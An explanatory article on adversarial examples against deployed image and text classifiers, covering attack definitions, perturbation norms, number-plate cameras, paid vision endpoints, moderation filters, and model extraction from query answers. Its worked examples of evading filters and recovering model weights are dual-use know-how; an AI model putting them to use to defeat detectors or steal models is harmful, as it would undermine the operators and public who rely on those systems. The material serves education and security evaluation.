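# Adversarial Examples against Deployed Vision and Text Classifiers: White-Box and Black-Box Attacks

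## Classifiers, adversarial examples and open deployment

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns an input one of a set of labels, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit" for a photograph, or "spam" or "legitimate" for an email. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the model mislabels it but a person would still label it correctly. Researchers in adversarial machine learning study such inputs, along with other attacks on learned models and the defences against them.

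The problem is most pressing in open deployment, where people outside the operator's control supply or shape the inputs. A spam filter has to accept mail from strangers, and a roadside camera photographs whatever drives past. Predictive models, including classifiers, still accounted for most industrial applications of AI according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, even though chatbots and other generative systems have spread quickly.

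### From pixels and words to a label

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture needs one number per pixel, often scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a colour picture needs three. A neural network passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds learned constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each label.

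The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. If the logits for "stop", "yield" and "speed limit" are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, softmax gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and the classifier returns "stop". Carlini and Wagner (2016) write the label as C(x) = argmaxᵢ F(x)ᵢ in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, where F(x)ᵢ is the softmax output for label i.

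People usually read a classifier's output scores as degrees of confidence, but the scores can mislead badly under attack. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fed altered images of digits to a digit-reading network, which misclassified 89.4% of them with an average confidence of 97.6%.

A text classifier must first convert text into numbers. The simplest way is to count the words and give each word a weight. The score is then g(x) = w·x + b, where x holds the counts, w the weights and b a constant. If a spam filter gives "prize" a weight of 1.5 and b is −2, a message that contains "prize" twice and no other weighted word scores 1. With the cut-off at zero, the filter marks it as spam. Newer text classifiers use a neural network instead of word counts, but they also output scores and a label.

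Commercial services add their own confidence cut-off. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells an image-recognition service that returns labels with confidence scores and lets the customer set the minimum score. The default minimum is 55% for general labels, according to AWS, and its *minConfidence* reference lists 50% for content-moderation labels. At the 50% default, an attacker can get a picture past the filter by lowering the correct label's confidence from 51% to 49%, without producing a wrong label.

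### Detectors and the confidence threshold

An object detector reports where objects are as well as what they are. Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) introduced one such detector, YOLO, in *You Only Look Once*. The network divides each image into a 7 by 7 grid and predicts two rectangular boxes per cell, or 98 per image. Each box has a position, a width, a height and a confidence. Training pushes the confidence towards zero where there is no object, and otherwise towards the overlap between the predicted box and the true one (the area they share divided by the area they cover together). For each cell, the network also predicts a probability for each of 20 classes.

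At run time, the system multiplies each box's class probability by its confidence and discards the box if the product is below a threshold. A box with a "stop sign" probability of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.7 scores 0.63, so with a threshold of 0.5 the sign appears in the output. If an attacker lowers the confidence to 0.5, the score drops to 0.45 and the system discards the box, even though the class probability is still 0.9.

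Hiding an object is harder than this suggests, because the attacker has to keep the confidence low for every box that covers it. Detectors have improved much since 2015, but their output has the same form. For example, AWS's *Instance* reference lists a bounding box and a confidence from 0 to 100 for a detected object.

### The formal definition

Write f for the classifier, x for the original input, y for its true label and δ for the perturbation, the change that the attacker makes. The attacker also has a budget ε, the largest permitted size of δ. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer:

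find δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε such that f(x + δ) ≠ y.

A targeted attack seeks one particular wrong answer t:

find δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε such that f(x + δ) = t, where t ≠ y.

For images, every value of x + δ must also stay between 0 and 1, or the result is not a valid image.

An untargeted attack on a stop sign aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a specific one, such as a speed limit of 80. With only two labels, as in a spam filter, the two goals are the same. With a thousand labels, the difficulty of a targeted attack depends heavily on the target label t, since turning one breed of dog into another is likely to be easier than turning a dog into a bus. Carlini and Wagner therefore reported separate results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest.

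Researchers search for adversarial examples in more than one way. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) fixed the wrong label and looked for the smallest perturbation δ that produced it, which measures how close an input lies to an error. Much of the later work instead fixes ε, the limit on the perturbation's size, and maximises the loss, which training tries to reduce. This measures how often the model fails within that limit.

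Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, also set a maximum distance and minimized the "malicious" score within it, because an input that barely crosses the threshold fails if the operator tightens the threshold slightly. All these searches are easiest in a white-box attack, where the attacker has the model's parameters, but black-box attacks don't require them.

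### Measuring the size of a change

The double bars in ‖δ‖ stand for a norm, a rule that reduces a list of changes to one number. Image papers mostly use two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, found by squaring the changes, adding them up and taking the square root.

Take an image of three grey pixels with values 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80, and three possible perturbations:

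| Change to each pixel | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|
| +0.03, −0.04, 0 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| +0.04, +0.04, +0.04 | 0.04 | about 0.07 |
| +0.05, 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

An ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 allows the first two perturbations but not the third, while an ℓ2 budget of 0.05 allows the first and third but not the second. A value of ε is therefore meaningful only when the norm is specified.

The gap widens with the size of the image. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. Moving every one of them by 1/255, the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.004 and an ℓ2 size of about 1.5. Moving a single value from its minimum to its maximum gives an ℓ2 size of 1, so the change that nobody could see is larger by that measure. Some researchers use a third measure, ℓ0, which counts how many pixels have changed.

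The choice of ε also depends on the data. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not react to changes finer than the sensor or file format records. They changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading image network of the time, gave to a photograph. Their ε was 0.007, which equals the smallest step of an 8-bit image on that network's number scale. For handwritten digits they allowed 0.25, because each pixel there is essentially "ink" or "no ink" and people can read the altered digits easily.

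Carlini and Wagner relied on earlier work that treats these norms as reasonable approximations of how different two images look to a person, though they added that no such measure is perfect. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) gave a counterexample in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Hardly anyone will notice if a photograph is shifted sideways by one pixel, but for most images the change is large in every norm of this family.

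### Two papers from 2013

Spammers and researchers had been evading simple spam filters for about a decade before neural networks became targets. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of work, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) complain of a widespread belief that the field began in 2014. The method changed in 2013. Vassilev and colleagues credit two groups with independently finding that an attacker could build the altered input by using optimisation on the model itself.

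Biggio and colleagues, who came from computer security, studied what they called evasion at test time, in which the attacker leaves the training alone and manipulates the input to the trained classifier. They began with a toy case, a classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, and made it read a 3 as a 7. They limited the total change to 5,000 grey levels, an average of about six levels out of 255 for each of the 784 pixels.

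The more serious test case was a detector of malicious PDF files that used counts of about 100 structural keywords. Removing content could break a file, so the attack only added keywords. With the detector set to flag 0.5% of harmless files by mistake, adding 5 to 10 keywords almost always got a malicious file past the linear version. Neural networks resisted the basic attack much better, but only because their score was nearly flat far from the boundary, so the search had no slope to follow. A second version of the attack, which also pulled each file towards the features of typical harmless files, overcame much of this resistance.

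Szegedy and colleagues, who came from deep learning, coined the term "adversarial examples". They reported that for every network and sample they tried, they could find a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original. Their best-known pictures fooled AlexNet, which had made deep learning the leading approach to image recognition a year earlier. AlexNet labelled a column of slightly altered photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two brightness steps.

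The PDF result is more directly relevant to deployed systems because it concerned a security task and the altered files still worked. The image result was more surprising because the networks were accurate on ordinary photographs, and few people had expected them to fail on images so similar to ones they classified correctly.

### Ordinary errors, poisoned data and break-ins

All classifiers make mistakes, and most mistakes involve no attacker. For example, fog may hide a sign, or a vehicle may look unlike any in the training data. Engineers estimate how often such mistakes happen by measuring accuracy on unmodified test inputs. Adversarial robustness is the share of test inputs for which no perturbation δ within the budget causes an error. It is harder to measure than accuracy because an attack may fail to find a δ that causes an error even when one exists.

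A classifier that withstands random noise can still fail on smaller, crafted changes. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on two small digit-recognition networks. Crafted changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced each network's accuracy to zero, while random noise of 0.1 caused no errors. In another comparison, noise of 1 made the digits hardly readable to people, but 51% were still classified correctly. The direction of a change matters far more than its size, and random testing almost never finds the harmful directions. A good score on noisy images is therefore weak evidence of safety against an attacker who searches for those directions.

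In the taxonomy of Vassilev and colleagues, a poisoning attack interferes with training, for instance by adding altered samples to the data, and so changes the model for everyone who later uses it. An adversarial example is used after training and leaves the model unchanged. Backdoor attacks combine the two, in that the attacker plants a pattern during training and later shows the same pattern to the finished model.

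Adversarial examples differ from attacks on the underlying computer platform, which Vassilev and colleagues leave to conventional cybersecurity. Someone who has stolen an administrator's password can switch the classifier off and needs no perturbation. An adversarial example arrives as ordinary input, such as an email, an uploaded photograph or a sign in front of a camera. The software around the model runs as designed, so an ordinary security patch does not remove the weakness.

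### Small size is a research convention

The condition ‖δ‖ ≤ ε has good technical reasons behind it. A tiny change leaves the true label y unchanged, so no person has to confirm it, and different laboratories can compare results at the same ε. But the condition describes an experiment, and readers can easily mistake it for a limit on real attackers.

Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences use the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly drawn input and may change it by at most ε. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need the changed input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or re-film a television screen, because viewers will tolerate visible changes as long as they can watch the fight. An attacker who wants cars to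 miss a stop sign can knock it over instead of altering it subtly. A spammer can draw an image from scratch, in which case there is no original x from which to measure a perturbation δ.

Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may work for longer before someone catches it. But subtlety is only one consideration, and an attacker who cannot stay within ε can exceed it. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) lists three limitations of the research, including the assumption that changes are imperceptible and the habit of attacking stand-alone models when deployed models are part of larger systems. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) expands on the second of these, noting that other components may process an input before the model receives it or act on the model's output, and that some inputs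 never reach a model at all.

A successful attack at a small ε is strong evidence that a model is fragile, but resistance at the same ε is much weaker evidence that a deployed system is safe, because a real attacker doesn't have to stay within that limit. A sticker on a road sign, for example, can be as large and visible as passers-by will tolerate.

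## How a deployed classifier loses control of its inputs

In practice, an attacker is limited mostly by who can supply inputs to the model, how often they can do so, and who looks at the results. These limits differ a good deal between a roadside camera, a paid image-recognition service and a filter for user posts.

### A number plate passing a roadside camera

British police run one of the largest camera networks of this kind. Their automatic number plate recognition (ANPR) cameras photograph passing vehicles, and software turns each plate into text. According to *National ANPR Service* (2020), an official data protection assessment with updates to March 2026, 12,076 camera sets and 1,878 mobile cameras submit an average of over 100 million reads a day. Press reports give higher camera counts for the United States. Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're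 spreading fast* put the number of plate readers at over 100,000 in August 2026, most of them from Flock Safety. A month later, TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* reported that Flock had about 120,000 plate readers and other cameras.

The input begins as a physical number plate, which the driver can clean, leave dirty, cover or swap. Weather and other traffic also affect what the camera captures. The operator's part starts with the photograph. Software reads the plate and compares the text with lists of vehicles of interest, and a match sends an alert to the police. The UK Home Office's *National ANPR Standards for Policing and Law Enforcement* (2026) requires fixed cameras to go from read to alarm within four seconds for 95% of reads. A police force that subscribes to a list must assess each match, so police-owned cameras also store a close-up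 of the plate, which an officer can compare with the text.

Drivers already exploit their control of the first stage. In September 2026 the UK Department for Transport listed three kinds of illegal plate in *Crackdown on illegal number plates with new government funded roads policing team*: copies of another vehicle's plate, "ghost plates" with a transparent film that stops cameras from reading them, and missing plates. Only the ghost plate resembles an adversarial example, since a person can presumably still read it. With a copied plate, the software correctly reads a number that belongs to another car. Lancefield (2025), in *Crackdown on ghost number plates urged over threat to ‘national security’*, reported that researchers estimate up to one in 15 vehicles may carry plates designed to evade the cameras.

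The operator can discard doubtful license plate reads, and Flock Safety says that it does not send low-confidence reads to users. This should spare officers some false matches, but not all of them. Engadget reported that police in Colorado had pulled over several drivers after Flock cameras confused a zero with the letter O. Discarding doubtful reads also helps drivers who want to evade the cameras, because they may only need to lower the software's confidence.

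### A picture sent to a paid endpoint

A prediction endpoint is an online address that takes an input and returns a model's output. Companies sell access to image-recognition models in this way. The customer opens an account, sends a picture file and pays for the answers. A driver has to work through a lens and changing light, but a customer can set the value of every pixel. Computer-vision endpoints also frequently return confidence scores for the top few labels, according to Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*

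Before returning an answer, the provider may resize or compress the uploaded picture and may run a detector for manipulated images. Panebianco and colleagues measured how much such steps disrupt an attack, using a standard image network in place of a commercial service. They used four attack methods to alter photographs of cats so that the network labelled them "dog", then compressed the altered pictures as JPEG files. Depending on the method, only 1% to 19% of the pictures still had roughly the same effect on the network after compression.

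Compression is weaker protection than this experiment suggests, because the images were compressed only after the attack was complete. If a provider compresses every upload, the scores the customer gets back already reflect the compression, so the customer can keep searching until a picture fools the classifier despite it.

The detector checked images for unusual frequency patterns. It caught 91% of the images from one well-known method but only about 1% of those from Panebianco and colleagues' own method. Such a detector is itself a classifier, so an attacker can choose inputs to evade it too.

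The provider can also monitor the account for sudden spikes in queries, which may look suspicious, and a long search for an adversarial example costs the customer money. But the customer is often a business that passes on pictures from its own users, such as a forum that buys AWS's content-moderation labels. The provider then knows the forum but may know nothing about the person who made the picture.

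### A post on a social platform

On a social platform, the user writes the text or edits the video and decides when to upload it. An automated filter scores the post, and the platform removes it, restricts it or leaves it up. Human moderators see some posts. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the platform must tell the user when it removes or restricts a post and explain why.

Platforms must also send these explanations to a public database, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. In September 2026 it showed 3.8 billion decisions from 367 platforms over 180 days, 43% of them fully automated. Unsafe or prohibited products are among the most common grounds, so many of these decisions have little to do with social media. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected 630 million decisions by the eight largest social platforms from the second half of 2025 in *Disarranged Harmonization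 of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*.

The share of automated decisions, 43% in the database, is less certain than the total and may be too low. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none, although their own reports describe extensive automation. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual, even though it made them almost instantly.

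People could do little of this work by hand at TikTok's scale. IT-Online reported that TikTok removed 184 million videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 178 million of them through automated detection. The removals were about 0.5% of all uploads, which implies roughly 400 million uploads a day. In the EU, automated systems made 94.1% of TikTok's removals in the first half of 2026 without human review, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). The company had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

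### Why accuracy on a test set does not carry over

Operators usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled inputs that they kept out of training. Write D for the distribution of inputs, meaning how often each kind of input turns up. Accuracy is then a probability:

accuracy = Pr[f(x) = y], for (x, y) drawn at random from D.

If a model labels 9,900 of 10,000 random test inputs correctly, its estimated accuracy is 99%, with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. This is a good estimate as long as future inputs also come from D. That assumption can fail by accident, such as when a new design of number plate appears, but an attacker violates it deliberately by choosing x after the operator has finalized the model. The attacker only needs to find and submit some x that the model gets wrong, however rare that x is under D.

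An attacker with no skill can submit random inputs to a model with 99% accuracy until it misclassifies one. The chance of at least one error in n independent tries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 1% for one try, 50% for 69 and 99% for 459. The first error takes 100 tries on average.

Suppose an attacker testing inputs on a model with 99% accuracy finds the first error on try 83. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the attacker can submit that input a thousand more times and get a thousand more errors. The model's accuracy on the attacker's inputs is now 0%, though it would still be 99% on a new random test. Raising the accuracy to 99.9% would lengthen the average search from 100 tries to 1,000, but the attacker could still repeat the error after finding it.

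The example overstates the attacker's chances by assuming that every error is useful, when a spammer gains nothing if the filter blocks a harmless message. But it also greatly understates the attacker's skill by assuming random changes. Szegedy and colleagues compared random changes with crafted ones and showed that random changes are a very poor way to find errors. A directed search can need far fewer tries.

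For a filter, accuracy can mislead even without an attacker. Most posts are harmless, so a filter can be right about nearly all posts while missing most of the forbidden ones. Recall, the share of forbidden posts that the filter catches, is the more relevant number. Trujillo and colleagues compiled the figures that platforms reported for their automated moderation:

| Platform | Accuracy | Recall |
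|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 93.8% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.92% | 0.15% |

If YouTube's figures all describe the same sample, about 1.1% of the content broke the rules, and a filter that never flagged anything would have had the same 98.9% accuracy. The recall is so low that it may partly reflect how the company counted, and YouTube reported 99.96% for advertisements. Trujillo and colleagues found problems in the reporting of all eight platforms, so all of these numbers are uncertain.

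TikTok's best-known figure is its claim, reported by Social Media Today, that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the EU were accurate. This is precision, the share of flagged posts that really break the rules, so it doesn't count rule-breaking posts that the filter missed.

Tests of roadside cameras largely exclude attackers. The Home Office requires fixed cameras to capture 98% of plates and to read 95% of those correctly, or about 93% overall. But the 98% applies only to plates that are visible to the human eye and meet the British standard for reflectivity. Testers check each rate on at least 250 consecutive vehicles. If one in 15 vehicles had an altered plate, a sample of 250 would contain about 17 of them, and any whose plates failed the reflectivity standard would not count against the camera's capture rate. The rule is fair for comparing cameras, but a camera that passes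 may still miss most of the drivers who try to evade it.

### Five properties compared

How easily someone can find and use a model's errors depends on the access that the system gives them.

| | Roadside plate camera | Paid image endpoint | Filter for user posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may submit? | Anyone who drives past | Any paying customer, and often that customer's users | Anyone with an account |
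| Are submitters identified? | Only through the plate | By account and payment, but the customer's users may be unknown | By account, which may not show who the person is |
| How many tries? | One per pass | As many as the customer pays for, within the provider's limits | Many, until the platform bans the account |
| Do they see the result? | Usually not | Yes, every time, often with scores | In part: whether the post stays up, and the reasons if it does not |
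| Does a person review it? | Matches with a list | Not unless the customer arranges it | A small share, plus appeals and reports |

The search in the worked example needs many tries and a visible result, and an endpoint offers both. A driver may pass dozens of cameras a day, but a camera gives no sign of whether it read the plate, so repeated passes teach the driver very little. An attack on a camera therefore usually needs preparation elsewhere, for example on a similar model that the attacker owns. The user of a social platform gets partial feedback, since a post that stays up may have passed the filter or may still be waiting for review.

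Attackers are hardest to identify at the roadside, because the licence plate is both the input and the only identification. If the software can't read the plate, the operator also loses the record of whose car it was. Some systems record other clues, and officers can search Flock's records for a vehicle's colour or a bumper sticker, according to Engadget, but the driver controls those too. An endpoint's provider, by contrast, still has the attacker's account details after a successful attack.

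In the two systems where human review is routine, it does not catch some of the software's errors. Officers look at matches, and a plate that the software misses produces no match. *National ANPR Service* acknowledges that many reads stay in the police database for 12 months and are then deleted automatically without anyone looking at them. If a camera can photograph a vehicle without finding a plate, the standards require it to record when this happens, so the police can at least count such vehicles.

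On social platforms, appeals correct wrongful removals. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years. But nobody appeals when a forbidden post stays up, so the platform depends on its own later checks or on reports from other people. In the second half of 2025, TikTok's entries in the EU database included about 59,000 actions taken after formal notices of illegal content from ordinary users and organisations, and 169 million taken on the company's own initiative.

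### What access control can do

An operator can limit who submits inputs, but each of these systems has to accept inputs from strangers to be useful. A plate camera cannot turn drivers away, though the state can punish them. In Britain, an incorrectly displayed plate can bring a fine of up to £1,000. British police are also testing goggles that identify plates criminals have made unreadable to cameras. An officer at the roadside then does the check instead of the camera, but can inspect only a tiny fraction as many plates as the cameras, which make 100 million reads a day.

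The provider of an endpoint has more control over access, since it can ask for proof of identity, refuse customers and limit the rate of queries. These measures make a long search for an adversarial input slower or riskier, but they don't rule out an attacker who is willing to pay and give a name, or one who reaches the model through an honest customer's website. A single altered picture may also look like any other upload.

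Platforms are the least able to restrict who supplies their inputs, because they depend on posts from the public. TikTok alone had 189 million monthly users in the EU in the first half of 2026. In a filing published by California's attorney general, TikTok says that it bans accounts that repeatedly break its rules. Bans work against people whose posts the company catches, but an account builds up no record of violations if its forbidden posts all get past the filter and nobody reports the account.

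## What the attacker knows, and how a closed model becomes known

What an attacker knows about a model determines which methods will work against it. A paid endpoint keeps its model on the provider's servers, while an ad blocker or a phone app puts the model on each user's device. Attackers often learn more after release, because people can reconstruct a model from its outputs or copy it off a device.

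### White-box, grey-box and black-box attacks

Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy for NIST, the US standards institute, sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the architecture (how the layers fit together) and the hyperparameters (settings that engineers choose before training). In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to send it queries. Grey-box attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters, or may know both but lack the training data.

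These definitions don't quite fit adversarial examples. Someone who has copied a model's architecture and parameters but has never seen its training data is a grey-box attacker under the general definition. Yet that person can compute the model's gradient, which shows how the loss changes with each input value, and needs nothing more for the strongest attacks. In its chapter on evasion, NIST describes the white-box attacker as someone who knows the architecture and parameters, and most research on adversarial examples uses the term this way.

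An attacker can also know the model without knowing the whole system. For example, they may have an exact copy of a network but not know that the provider compresses every picture before passing it to the network. NIST's definition of white-box attacks therefore includes adaptive attacks, which take the operator's defences into account.

### What the term "black-box" leaves out

The term "black-box" covers attackers in very different positions. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by four properties:

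- **Queries.** Some attackers can test inputs on the target before they submit the final one. Others cannot, such as a malware author who has no access to the victim's filter.
- **Feedback.** The target may return only a label, scores for the k most likely labels (top-k), or scores for every label.
- **Quality of data.** The attacker's own data may overlap completely, partly or not at all with the data behind the target model.
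- **Quantity of data.** The attacker may or may not have enough data to train a useful model.

With a limit of 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack that Suya and colleagues cite succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks that used all the scores succeeded almost every time. Attackers also do better when they have models of their own. One well-known query attack needed 2,317 queries on average, but the average fell to 117 when the researchers first tried examples made on four other models and used the query attack only where those failed. Both versions eventually succeeded every time, so a report of "100% success in a black-box setting" would not distinguish them.

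The table below places some real systems on this grid. The first four come from Suya and colleagues' discussion, with some details added, and the last two are the camera and the post filter from the previous section.

| System | Queries beforehand? | Feedback | Data within the attacker's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision or Clarifai | Yes, for a fee | Top-k scores (at most 200 labels for Clarifai) | Plenty of web pictures, with unknown overlap |
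| Face check | Yes, if it allows repeated attempts | Match or no match | Perhaps a few photographs taken in the same conditions |
| Malware filter on a victim's computer | No | None | Varies |
| Encrypted model on the attacker's own computer | Yes, without limit | Possibly all scores | Varies |
| Roadside plate camera | No, in practice | None | Plenty of photographs of plates |
| Filter for user posts | Yes, one post at a time | Whether the post stays up | Plenty of public posts |

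The encrypted model in the fourth row runs in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that hides its contents even from the computer's owner. The attacker cannot read the parameters but can query the model as often as they like without anyone noticing, whereas the provider of an online endpoint can at least count the queries.

This grid has 24 combinations of three levels of data quality, two of quantity and four kinds of access, and Suya and colleagues found no published attack for 12 of them. Only one paper had presented an attack designed for top-k scores, although commercial endpoints commonly return them. Nobody had studied attackers with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's. This may be the most realistic case, since anyone can download pictures from the web but few people can obtain a company's training set. Published success rates may therefore be a poor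 measure of how often real attackers would succeed against a commercial service.

Suya and colleagues also treat publicly released models as a separate resource. An attacker who downloads a model trained on pictures similar to the target's training data benefits from those pictures without having them.

### Should a test assume a white-box attacker?

Many researchers test classifiers against white-box attacks even when the operator keeps the model secret. According to NIST, they do this mainly to measure how well a system withstands the worst case and to evaluate its defences.

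A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, since anyone with a copy of the model can query it and ignore the parameters. The best black-box attack therefore cannot beat the best white-box attack on the same inputs with the same budget ε.

Suppose an operator tests a classifier on 1,000 pictures that it labels correctly, and for 600 of them, some perturbation within the budget causes an error. A white-box attack finds such a perturbation for 550 pictures, and a black-box attack limited to 1,000 queries finds one for 200. If the operator runs only the black-box test, the classifier appears to withstand attack on 80% of the pictures. If the same model then leaks, attackers can use the white-box attack, and the figure drops to 45%.

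The true worst case in this example is 40%, because the white-box attack missed 50 pictures. Only the best possible attack gives a guaranteed bound. A badly chosen white-box attack can find fewer errors than a black-box one when a defence makes the gradient useless without removing the errors. NIST describes a history of defences that did well in weak tests and then failed against better attacks.

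The other argument for the white-box assumption is that secrets leak. Cryptographers have long followed a principle, published by Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy has the machine, as long as the key is secret. A classifier fits this principle poorly because it has no small key to replace. An operator can change a leaked password in a minute, but has to replace a leaked model by training a new one, which may share many of the old one's errors if it learns from the same data.

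The white-box assumption can overstate the risk to a closed service. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind, since they need only the interface that ordinary customers use. If a model stays on the provider's servers and the provider blocks accounts after a few hundred suspicious queries, a white-box success rate of 100% is a very poor guide to how often real attacks will succeed.

An operator who overestimates the risk may also give honest users slightly worse results by defending against attacks that never come. According to NIST, adversarial training, in which engineers add adversarial examples to the training data with their correct labels, usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and makes training expensive.

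The white-box assumption is right for a model that ships to users, because some users will be attackers. For a closed service, it is better to run both white-box and black-box tests, and to report the black-box result with the number of queries, the feedback and the data the attacker was assumed to have. The white-box result then shows how much the operator's security depends on keeping the model secret.

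### Extracting a model from its answers

Model extraction means reconstructing a model from its responses to queries. NIST classes it as an attack on privacy because it directly exposes confidential information about the model. An attacker who wants adversarial examples can use it to turn black-box access into something close to white-box access.

Logistic regression, a simple classifier with two labels, shows how this works. With two inputs, it computes the sum z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where w₁ and w₂ are weights and b is a constant called the bias. It then converts z into a probability:

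p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The attacker can reverse the conversion, because ln(p / (1 − p)) = z. This quantity is known as the log-odds. Suppose an endpoint runs such a model and returns p to three decimal places:

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Returned p | Log-odds | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.500 | 0 | b = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.269 | −1 | w₂ = −1 |

The model has three unknown numbers, and the attacker can recover them all with three queries. The attacker can then check the copy with a new input such as (3, 1). The copy gives z = 3 − 1 = 2 and p = 0.881, and the endpoint should return the same p.

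An attacker needs n + 1 queries to recover a logistic regression with n inputs. That is 785 queries for a model that takes 784-pixel digit images, and 150,529 for one that takes 224 by 224 colour images.

Rounding the scores gives the provider only limited protection. If the endpoint returned only one decimal place, the second and third answers would be 0.7 and 0.3, and the attacker would calculate weights of about 0.85 and −0.85. These are too small in magnitude, but their ratio is correct, so the attacker still knows which changes to the input raise the score fastest.

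Hiding the scores altogether makes extraction slower. The attacker can hold x₂ at 1 and search for the x₁ at which the label changes. The label is negative at x₁ = 0 and positive at x₁ = 4, so the attacker tries the midpoint and keeps whichever half contains the change. Ten steps narrow the range from 4 to about 0.004, around x₁ = 1. A second search with x₂ = 2 finds the change near x₁ = 2. The line through (1, 1) and (2, 2) is the boundary between the two labels.

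After roughly 20 queries, the attacker can predict the label of almost any input. An attacker who only wants to cross the boundary doesn't need the scale of the weights, which remains unknown because weights of (1, −1) and (2, −2) with zero bias produce the same labels everywhere.

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated model extraction on commercial services from Amazon and BigML, and showed that extraction was still possible when the service withheld its confidence scores.

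### Why deep networks are harder

Most work on exact extraction deals with networks built from ReLU neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. A network with one input and one such neuron might compute f(x) = 3 · max(0, x − 2). Its output is 0 up to x = 2 and then rises with a slope of 3. An attacker who sees outputs of 0 at x = 0 and x = 1, 3 at x = 3 and 6 at x = 4 can extend the sloping line back to zero and locate the bend at x = 2. The position of the bend and the change in slope describe everything about the neuron that an outsider can observe.

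A large network has thousands of neurons or more, each adding its own bends, and the attacker has to work out which bends belong to the same neuron. Bends from the first layer are flat surfaces in input space, but those from deeper layers change direction wherever an earlier neuron switches on or off. The attacker therefore has to recover the layers in order, and an error in one layer spoils the recovery of the next.

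*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) shows that a single neuron that is nearly always on can stop a label-only attack until the attacker recovers that neuron's parameters. Seeing such a neuron switch off becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. The paper proposes a workaround that uses information from later layers, but concludes that label-only extraction does not always run in polynomial time, the usual standard for a practical algorithm.

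Exact extraction has still advanced quickly. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) dates the earliest work on extraction to 1991, the exact recovery of logistic regression models to 2016, and that of ReLU networks with one or two hidden layers to 2020. Cryptographers then took up the problem, treating the parameters much like the secret key of a cipher.

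*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, September 2026) reported the first complete extraction of trained deep ReLU networks from labels alone. The attacker looks for bends in the boundary between two labels, because a bend shows that a neuron has switched between active and inactive. Several bends from the same neuron reveal its weights, except that the attacker cannot yet tell on which side of the bend the neuron is active.

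Earlier work answered this question by walking along the boundary and measuring how far it ran before a later neuron switched. The walk needed 100 to 1,000 starting points per neuron, and it had been tested on trained models only with access to their internals. Ito and colleagues instead take bends they have already collected and compare the neuron's weights with the boundary's direction on each side. The comparison needs no further queries and usually works with about 50 bends. On a digit-reading network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, it gave the right answer for 506 of 510 neurons in the deeper layers, excluding those that never switch.

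The complete attack worked on much smaller networks, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 test inputs. These inputs were random numbers, not pictures of digits or clothes, so the figure doesn't directly measure how well a copy would imitate the original on real images.

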